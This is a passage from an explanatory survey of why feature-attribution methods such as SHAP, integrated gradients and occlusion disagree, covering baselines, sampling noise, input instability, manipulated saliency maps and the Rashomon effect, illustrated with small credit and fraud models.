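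In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) studied networks trained on data with AND and OR rules like these. None of the methods they analysed captured all the necessary information in every scenario. They recommend adding scores for pairs of features. A pairwise score would distinguish the model that needs both signs, where the pair's interaction is +1, from the model that needs only one, where it is −1.

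### The choice of baseline

If we compare the same customer with someone who has sign a but not b, the baseline is (1, 0). Both people have a = 1, so a cannot account for the difference between their scores. Adding b raises the score from 0 to 1, and b gets all the credit. With a baseline of (0, 1), a gets all of it. The same method applied to the same prediction can therefore give b half of the credit, all of it or none, depending on the baseline.

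Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all agree when the baseline is (1, 0). Only one feature differs between the customer and that baseline, so there is no joint effect to divide. Changing the baseline can therefore create or remove a disagreement.

Each baseline corresponds to a different question, such as why this customer looks riskier than someone with no warning signs, or why they look riskier than other customers with sign a. Sarpong and Commey argue that depending on the baseline is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. They cite experiments by Sturmfels and colleagues in which replacing a baseline of zero with the average input could reverse the sign of most features' attributions.

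Some baselines can also have unintended effects. With a black baseline, integrated gradients always assign an attribution of zero to a pure black pixel, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. Even if a network recognised a black cat by its fur, the fur would get almost no attribution.

### Filling in absent features

SHAP can fill in absent features with values from other cases in the data. It can draw these values from all the cases (independently) or only from cases that match the known features (conditionally).

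Suppose a third of customers have neither sign, a third have only a, and a third have both, so b never occurs without a. The table shows the fraud model's average score under each rule.

| What is known | Absent features drawn independently | Absent features drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a = 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| b = 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the row for b = 1, independent drawing gives an average of 2/3 because two-thirds of all customers have sign a. But this average includes imaginary customers who have b without a. Conditional drawing uses only real customers with b, all of whom also have a, so it gives an average of 1.

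The Shapley values of a and b are 1/6 and 1/2 with independent drawing, and 1/12 and 7/12 with conditional drawing. Both pairs add up to 2/3, the difference between the customer's score and the average. But b gets three times as much credit as a with independent drawing, and seven times as much with conditional drawing.

Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, has a setting for each rule, so two analysts can run the same software on the same model and get different Shapley values. Neither rule is always safe. Independent drawing relies on the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that may not appear in its training data. Conditional drawing can credit a feature the model doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one it does use, even in a linear model. It also requires an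 estimate of how all the features depend on one another, which is hard to obtain when there are many.

### Sampling noise

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, fits a linear formula to altered copies of the input, as LIME does, but it weights the copies differently. For a copy that keeps a group $S$ out of $d$ features, where $S$ is neither empty nor complete, KernelSHAP uses the weight

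$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With seven features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 1/7 to a copy that keeps one or six of them, but only 1/70 to a copy that keeps three or four. Lundberg and Lee showed that these weights turn the coefficients into Shapley values if the method evaluates every group of features. LIME's weights give different results. If they halve with each feature switched off, the attributions for the fraud model are (2/3, 2/3), while KernelSHAP's are (1/2, 1/2), and more computing would not remove this difference.

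Sampling adds random error to this difference. Suppose a program estimates the Shapley values of the fraud model from ten random orders. In each order, the sign that enters last gets the full point. The two signs have equal true values, but the ten orders split five to five only about a quarter of the time. In the other runs, one sign looks more important. Each estimate has a typical error of 0.16 with ten orders and 0.016 with a thousand. Sampling error is the only cause described here that more computation reduces.

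### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The team then measured the disagreement among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, gradient × input (which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input). They compared the methods on two tables of data (COMPAS and German Credit, which has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants) and on collections of news articles and photographs.

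Sampling noise can't be the main cause of the disagreement on COMPAS. The dataset has seven features, which form only 128 possible groups, so KernelSHAP could evaluate every group and return exact Shapley values. For the other sampling methods, the researchers added samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. Yet for a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that the features one method ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by the other.

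The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree. This is expected from their definitions, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure rates of change, while the other two multiply a rate by the feature's value or by its distance from a baseline. The same pattern appeared for logistic regression, a simple model that passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, so it isn't specific to large networks.

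Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network compared with logistic regression, as expected if interactions contribute to it. It was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, perhaps because German Credit has more features and so allows more rankings. On the news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words.

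Agreement between methods varied most for photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored regions matters, but the two pairs also use different methods, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

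A second study examined how people choose between conflicting explanations. Each of 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies, saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. They judged the explanations to mostly or completely disagree in 68% of cases. The researchers had picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is.

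When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was offered and gradient × input only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here. For example, the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on the word "Posting", and a user who preferred the more sensible-looking explanation would have missed that.

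Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. That figure is based on the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and two measured which explanation was more faithful. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but the answers show little sign of an agreed procedure.

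### Different ways to hide part of a radar image

In occlusion, the choice of patch and what replaces it can reverse an explanation. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks water in satellite radar images, using about 450 labelled images from eleven floods. They replaced one patch at a time and recorded how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the area that the network had marked as water. A patch supported the prediction if replacing it lowered this probability, and counted against the prediction if replacing it raised the probability.

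Patch size affected both the scores and what they measured. Large patches got higher scores because they altered more of the image. A large square over a narrow river also covered the banks, so its score mixed the effects of water and land. Small patches, and patches that followed the outlines in the image, gave clearer maps.

The researchers tried replacing each patch with the lowest value in the image data, the average value of land, a random value typical of the surrounding area, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. The lowest value was a poor way to remove information because water usually looks dark on radar, so a very dark patch on land resembles water. These dark patches disturbed the network's predictions, so the maps marked land as important almost everywhere.

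The clearest contradiction appeared in a group of images that showed mainly wide rivers, with fairly even amounts of water and land. When the researchers filled patches with the average value of land, the maps showed water supporting the prediction and land counting against it. When they shuffled the pixels instead, the maps showed the opposite. The network, the images and the basic method were the same in both cases.

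They then tested faithfulness by deleting the regions that each map ranked highest and scoring how well the network still marked the water, from 0 to 1. For maps made with the lowest value, the score stayed near 0.8 at first, so the network did not rely on the top-ranked regions. For maps made with the average value of land, the score fell to about 0.3 after the first tenth of the deletions in images with only tiny spots of water, but it barely changed at first in several other groups of images. No replacement generally produced more faithful maps than the others.

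The faithfulness test had a similar weakness. When Schlegel and Hänsch first deleted regions by adding noise, the network classified the noise as water regardless of what it replaced. They switched to replacing water with average land and land with average water, which may favour maps made with a similar replacement. The study covers one network and one kind of image, and a grey patch in an ordinary photograph may be less misleading. But it shows that the same prediction can have different occlusion maps, depending on what replaces the hidden region.

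### Questions that SHAP and integrated gradients may not answer

A method can compute its own quantity exactly and still not answer the user's question. A refused applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may ask whether a model reacts to a feature that it should ignore. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether attributions can answer such questions. Their main theorem concerns methods with two properties:

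- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The gradient and occlusion are not complete. In the fraud example, the gradient's attributions add up to 3 and occlusion's add up to 2, instead of 1.

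Suppose a credit score depends only on the number of open accounts, an applicant has 10, and the baseline is 0. Model A adds half a point for each account. Model B adds one point for each account up to 8, then subtracts 1.5 points for each further one. Both models give the applicant 5 points and someone with no accounts 0 points, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 5 in both cases. But opening another account would raise the score to 5.5 under model A and lower it to 3.5 under model B, so a reader can't predict the effect from the attribution alone.

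An attribution of zero is no more informative. If a model adds a point for each account up to 5 and subtracts one for each further account, an applicant with 10 accounts gets the same score as someone with none, so the attribution is 0. Yet closing one account would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues point to researchers who analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

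The theorem turns this into a test between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it". The user sees the attribution and has to decide between them. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision among all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest among all models with the second. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for interpreting its attributions,

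$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule beats guessing.

The theorem holds under two conditions. First, the baseline must include values of the feature outside the range in question, as a baseline of 0 accounts does when the range is 9 to 11. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside that range is enough. Second, the model class must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do show which way the output will move.

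The theorem defines specificity and sensitivity as worst cases over a whole model class, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead for a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

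For a small enough change to a feature, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even here, because they also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. For example, a bank can test whether one more account would help by running the model with 11 accounts instead of 10. The number of runs needed rises steeply when many features change together. In their example, testing whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs per model to catch over 90% of the models that do, even with a known limit on how fast the output can change.

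Later papers have described this theorem inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. But SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both properties in the theorem, and in the accounts example they give exactly the same answer, though it doesn't settle the applicant's question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising because nobody expects a linear explanation to fit a highly non-linear model. The model class does have to be rich, but the individual models that cause the trouble can be very simple, like Model B, which changes direction only once.

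### Should different methods agree at all?

The main explanation offered for this disagreement is that most of these methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and how to pass the output back through the network's layers. Methods that differ in these choices compute different quantities, so Sarpong and Commey expect them to disagree.

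One proposal is to check for other causes of a difference between two methods before reporting it as a disagreement. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and score the same features, then compares their baselines and their rules for absent features, and then reruns each method with more samples to measure the sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

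This reply explains much of the evidence, including why the gradient-based methods split into two groups in the experiments of Krishna and colleagues, and why signs reversed in the flood maps, where each replacement amounted to a different question about the network. But Krishna and colleagues compared whole methods and did not vary the baseline, the treatment of absent features and the weighting one at a time, so their figures don't show what percentage of the disagreement each cause explains.

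When methods that use different choices disagree, the model can be part of the reason, so Sarpong and Commey go too far in attributing the disagreement to the choices alone. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values agree on the linear fraud model but disagree on the version with a ReLU, even though only the model changed. When two methods share a baseline and a rule for absent features, a difference between their results is evidence that the model uses interactions, which a user may well want to know.

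The reply also leaves users to choose a method, often with no good basis for choosing. Radar data, for example, has no neutral value that means "nothing here". A bank can compare a refused applicant with the average applicant, the average approved applicant or someone who narrowly qualified, and get a different main reason each time. Each explanation can be correct for its comparison, but an applicant who receives only a list of reasons cannot tell which comparison the bank made.

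## Can an explanation change when the input barely does?

Even a single explanation method can give very different reasons for the same model's outputs on two nearly identical inputs. This is called input instability.

Suppose a bank measures card debt and car loans on a scale from 0 to 1, and its model takes the larger of the two as the risk score. A single ReLU is enough to compute this:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

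One applicant has a card debt of 1.00 and a car loan of 0.99. Another has a card debt of 0.99 and a car loan of 1.00. Both get a score of 1.00. The gradient attributes the score entirely to card debt for the first applicant and entirely to the car loan for the second, so two people with almost the same debts get opposite explanations.

Both gradients are correct, but only over a tiny range. The first applicant can lower the score by repaying card debt, but only to 0.99, because the car loan is then the larger debt, so paying off half the card debt would help no more than paying off 1% of it.

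| Method | Applicant (1.00, 0.99) | Applicant (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |

Integrated gradients jump as well, because card debt is the larger debt all along the path to the first applicant and the car loan is larger all along the path to the second. Shapley values and occlusion use only the model's outputs, which never jump in a ReLU network. With a fixed baseline, their attributions can't jump either, although they can change quickly where the output is steep. But the top-ranked feature switches under all four methods, so a refusal letter that named only the main reason would change no matter which method the bank used.

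### Curvature and smoothing

The gradient jumps because the graph of the maximum has a sharp crease where the two debts are equal. To round off the crease, we can replace the ReLU with a smooth function called softplus, which has an adjustable sharpness β:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The higher β is, the closer softplus comes to a ReLU. In the smooth version of the maximum, the gradient for card debt is

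$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (x_1 - x_2)}}$$

and the car loan gets the rest of the credit. With β = 10, the first applicant's shares are about 0.525 for card debt and 0.475 for the car loan, and the second applicant's are the reverse. Each share now changes by 0.05 between the applicants instead of by 1. With β = 100, the first applicant's shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and with β = 1,000 almost all the credit goes to card debt again.

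Curvature describes how fast the gradient changes from one point to the next. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on this change for a model that applies one smooth function $H$ to a weighted sum of the features:

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \;\le\; \max|H''| \cdot \lVert w \rVert^2 \cdot \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

Here $H''$ is the curvature of $H$ and $w$ is the list of weights. The limit also holds for the smooth maximum, because its extra term $x_2$ adds the same amount to the gradient everywhere. The curvature of softplus is at most β/4, or 2.5 when β = 10. The weights are 1 and −1, so their squares add up to 2, and the two applicants are 0.0141 apart. The limit is therefore 2.5 × 2 × 0.0141, or about 0.071, which is also about how much the gradient changes. Doubling β doubles the limit, and a true ReLU has no such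 limit.

The drawback of smoothing is that the explanation describes a slightly different model. With β = 10, the smooth model gives both applicants a score of 1.06 instead of 1.00. With β = 1, the explanation for an applicant with debts of 1.00 and 0.50 gives the car loan 38% of the credit, although a small change to that loan would not affect the bank's actual score.

### Small changes to photographs

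In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that trained image classifiers have this problem too. They took 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They changed each photograph too slightly for a person to notice and compared the saliency maps before and after. They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference image.

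Random noise was enough to alter the maps. When the researchers randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels (images usually have 256), on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 under all three methods. The maps looked less different than this figure suggests, because their overall shape stayed much the same and only local patches changed.

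Changes designed to alter the explanation had a far stronger effect, while the label stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. In one case, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it. Of the three methods, integrated gradients produced the explanations that were hardest to alter.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the problem to non-linearity combined with a large number of input features. A linear model doesn't have this problem, because its gradient is the same for every input. The number of features matters because small changes add up. Suppose a unit gives each of its d inputs a weight of 1/√d, so that the squared weights always sum to 1. If every input rises by 0.01, the weighted sum rises by 0.01 × √d, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs but 2.2 for 50,000. A change that is invisible in any one pixel can therefore push a unit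 well past the bend in its ReLU. As expected, explanations were harder to disturb for the smaller images of CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixel photographs) than for those of ImageNet.

Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that such changes could produce almost any explanation they chose. They altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that it looked the same, yet its saliency map became that of a cat in another photograph. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The classification never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. Four network designs gave comparable results.

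Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient in a new direction. In the bank's model, the applicants with a score of 1.00 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1, 1), and the two applicants are on either side of that corner. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that in a softplus network, the change in the gradient's direction is at most the distance along the surface times β times a constant that depends on the weights. This limit covers only the gradient method.

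They also tested the idea by leaving the classifier unchanged and computing its explanations from a copy with softplus in place of ReLU. As they lowered β, the original map reappeared, even for methods that the proof doesn't cover. A β of around 1 worked well. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as many calculations. The bank's model illustrates why the two are related. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so card debt gets a share equal to the fraction of copies in which it is the larger debt. This fraction changes gradually as the debts change.

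Smoothing is only a partial defence. Someone who knows about it can try to manipulate the smoothed explanation directly, although Dombrowski and colleagues found this considerably harder than manipulating an unsmoothed one.

### Explanations that are too stable

A map that gave every pixel the same score would pass any stability test, although it would not depend on the network at all. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation hardly changed when they randomised a network's weights. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such networks do no better than guessing on new images.

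The gradient maps of these networks differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0, so a viewer could easily have found them sensible. Integrated gradients with a black baseline always gives the black background a score of zero, so the outline of the digit appears whatever the network has learned.

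As Dombrowski and colleagues increased smoothing by lowering β, they noticed that gradient maps looked more like those of guided backpropagation and similar methods. Some of the stability gained may therefore come from the maps depending more on the image and less on the network, though neither team tested this.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation.

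The experiments in this 2021 paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to recognise only one of them. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed clearly from the maps for a random network. The images in the original test may therefore have caused the failures on it, since most of them show a single object that any outline would pick out.

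### Is the method or the model at fault?

The maps differed because the network behaves differently at the original image and the changed one. The gradient was correct for both, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the methods were broken. The bank's model also behaves differently for the two applicants, so a method that gave both the same gradient would be wrong about at least one of them.

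That defence works only for users who want to know about very small changes. An applicant who reads "card debt" as the reason will probably expect paying off much of it to help, but it wouldn't. The Shapley values of 0.505 and 0.495 are more informative for this applicant because they show that the two debts matter about equally, although they don't show that the applicant would have to reduce both.

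Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) that the usual stability tests fail to distinguish weaknesses of the network from weaknesses of the explanation method. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. If the network responds differently to two images, there is little reason to expect the same explanation for both. They propose comparing explanations only between images that are close together, get the same label and have similar output scores.

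To test the proposal, they compared well-trained and badly trained networks. On CIFAR-10, where the two networks had accuracies of 84% and 57%, an older measure ranked integrated gradients as the least stable method for the good network but the fourth most stable for the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both. This suggests that the new measure depends less on the quality of the network, but it doesn't fully separate the method from the model. For example, the bank's two applicants have identical scores and nearly identical debts, so the measure would count the jump in their explanations against the gradient method, even though the jump accurately reflects the model.

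Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful, while integrated gradients was less stable and more faithful. They leave open whether there is a general trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

Another test is whether explanations change at the right places. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records which parts most affect the prediction and which most affect the explanation. For a good method, the two sets of parts should be similar. In a photograph of a deer, the prediction depended mainly on the head and the front of the body, but several methods' explanations also changed when parts of the background were hidden. The test penalises maps that never change as well as maps that change for no reason. It would also penalise the gradient in the bank's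 model, where the explanation rightly changes even though the prediction does not.

Definitions of stability can also be circular. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a definition in which an explanation is stable if it hardly changes when unimportant features vary slightly. For the bank's first applicant, the gradient gives the car loan no importance, yet raising that loan from 0.99 to 1.01 reverses the explanation. This reversal counts as instability only if the car loan is unimportant, and the explanation was supposed to establish whether it is.

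The stability of a network's explanations depends on both the network and the explanation method, so calling them stable means little without naming the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, give an example from chest X-rays, although they changed the network by further training rather than changing the input. On 2,430 images, they measured the overlap between the areas highlighted before and after this training. With one method, the network InceptionV3 had more stable maps than DenseNet201, with overlaps of 0.78 and 0.70. With a closely related method, the order reversed, with overlaps of 0.64 and 0.69.

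### Training a network to have steadier explanations

If the model is partly responsible, training it differently should help. One candidate is adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause errors so that its predictions hold steady under small changes. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image collections, using 1,000 test images from each that all the networks classified correctly. Adversarial training concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels and made them change less when the researchers added noise to the image.

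A second measure, relative output stability, got worse. It divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the network's raw outputs, and takes the worst case among nearby images with the same label:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert,\ \varepsilon\bigr)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the explanation, $z$ is the list of raw outputs and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower values are better. The researchers also added a filter that slightly blurs the network's internal activations during adversarial training. The table gives their results for the plain gradient.

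| Images | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

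Blurring recovered some of the lost stability, but on this measure the ordinary networks remained the best on all three collections.

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations of adversarially trained networks can fluctuate even when the outputs hardly move. But part of the increase may come from how the measure works. Suppose an explanation changes by 20% while the outputs change by 2, a ratio of 0.1. If adversarial training cuts these changes to 10% and 0.5, the ratio doubles to 0.2, although the explanation has become steadier. Dividing by $\phi(x)$ has a similar effect, because maps concentrated on a few pixels have many scores near zero, where even a tiny change is large in relative terms. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions without contradicting each other. A user who cares only about whether similar images get similar maps has more reason to look at the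 first.

The study also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in the classification was 2.0 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.1 with maps from adversarially trained ones and 3.1 with blurring added. Yet on both datasets, the networks whose classifications the students trusted more made about twice as many errors as the ordinary ones.

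## Why do equally accurate models give different reasons?

Two models can be equally accurate and make the same decision about a person for different reasons. Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers and looks at two warning signs, missed payments and high debt.

| Warning signs | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 20 |
| Missed payments only | 10 | 5 |
| High debt only | 10 | 5 |
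| Neither | 60 | 0 |

A model that refuses everyone with missed payments makes 10 mistakes on these records. It refuses 5 people who repaid and approves 5 who defaulted. Three other simple rules make 10 mistakes each. The Shapley values below explain the refusal of an applicant with both signs. A refusal counts as 1, and the baseline is someone with neither sign.

| The model refuses people with | Accuracy | Missed payments | High debt |
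|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| High debt | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Both signs | 90% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either sign | 90% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All four models reject this applicant, but one explanation attributes the rejection only to missed payments and another only to debt. The explanation method, baseline and data are the same for all four, and the bank's records give no reason to prefer one model over the others.

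### The Rashomon set

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that when several models fit the data equally well but imply different explanations, it is unclear which explanation to prefer. He called this problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing (*The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning*, 2025).

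Fisher, Rudin and Dominici gave the set of such models a formal definition in 2019, which Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, restate as

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathrm{E}[L(f(x), y)] \le \mathrm{E}[L(\tilde f(x), y)] + \varepsilon \right\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the model class, $L$ is the loss (a penalty for wrong predictions), $\tilde f$ is a reference model, usually a very good one, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The averages cover the whole population. If the loss is 1 for each mistake, all four of the bank's models belong to the set even with a tolerance of zero.

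Fisher and colleagues used the set to measure how much a feature's importance can vary among good models. If the bank shuffles the missed-payments column at random, the first model's error rises from 10% to 42%, while the second model's error stays at 10%. So the importance of missed payments ranges from zero to at least 32 percentage points, depending on which good model the bank uses.

Nobody can list every network in a Rashomon set, so researchers train many networks and keep those that are nearly as accurate as the best one on held-out data. This sample contains only models that ordinary training reaches, so it can miss other good ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) suggest that large Rashomon sets explain why many standard algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, and why a simpler model is often just as accurate. Noise in the data tends to make the sets larger.

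### Why training can end at different functions

For some model classes, the best model is unique. The average of two linear formulas, for example, is also a linear formula. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ both have the lowest mean squared error that any linear formula can achieve. The error of their average $h$ is

$$\mathrm{E}[(h-y)^2] = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}[(f-y)^2] + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}[(g-y)^2] - \tfrac14\,\mathrm{E}[(f-g)^2]$$

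If $f$ and $g$ made different predictions, the last term would give $h$ a lower error than either, which is impossible because they already have the lowest. So they must make the same predictions. By the same argument, if two linear formulas have errors within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most $4\varepsilon$. Their weights can still differ if the features are strongly correlated.

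*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that random training in a non-convex class of models can produce models that disagree on typical inputs, even if they learned from the same data. A class is convex if it contains the average of any two of its members. Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because averaging the outputs of two generally takes a larger network.

Three random choices usually affect the weights a network ends up with. The first is the starting weights, which matter because training improves them only in small steps. The second is the order of the data, which determines which examples change the weights first. The third is dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

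### Different weights, same function

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. The units in a layer of 256 can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁰ ways. Doubling the weights and constant going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out of it also leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(2z)/2 = ReLU(z).

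Changes like these don't affect attributions. The gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes, so they give identical results for identical functions. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among the units that contributed to it, working back layer by layer to the input features. Reordering units doesn't change its results, but it can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function through different steps. Some researchers consider this acceptable, since two procedures can reach the same answer in different ways. But it means that a difference between two LRP explanations doesn't prove that the networks compute different functions.

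### Which random choices matter most?

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 8,000 networks in pools of 100. Within a pool, they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout choices, or all three. They repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples per weight update). They used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units for three tabular datasets, which described spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms. They used ResNet-20, a deeper network designed for images, for the image collections Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

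They kept the networks in each pool whose test accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best, and tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They measured how much the predictions disagreed using ambiguity, the share of test inputs for which at least two of these networks predict different classes. The bank's four models have an ambiguity of 20% because their predictions differ for the 20 borrowers with exactly one warning sign.

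The researchers generated explanations with the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP, then measured the top-k overlap for the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. They only compared networks that predicted the same class for the input. The table summarises the usual pattern for the three tabular datasets. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy on the spoken letters with a batch size of 32.

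| What varied | Spread of accuracy | Networks close to the best | Ambiguity | Top-k overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1.6 points | Fewest | High | Low |
| Order of the data | 1.2 points | Most | Low | High |
| Dropout | 0.9 points | Second most | Low | High |
| All three | 1.5 points | Few | High | Low |

Networks that started from different weights had the least similar explanations. Varying everything at once gave about the same result as varying only the starting weights, which suggests that the starting weights cause most of the disagreement on these datasets. The pattern was similar for all four attribution methods and all four list lengths.

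Apicella and colleagues used the same seed whenever they held the starting weights fixed, which is a limitation because the effects of data order and dropout might be different with other starting weights. On the waveforms, with a batch size of 32, networks trained from these fixed weights had an average accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 84.5% for networks with varied starting weights, so the fixed weights were apparently slightly worse than average.

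### Why a larger set can disagree less

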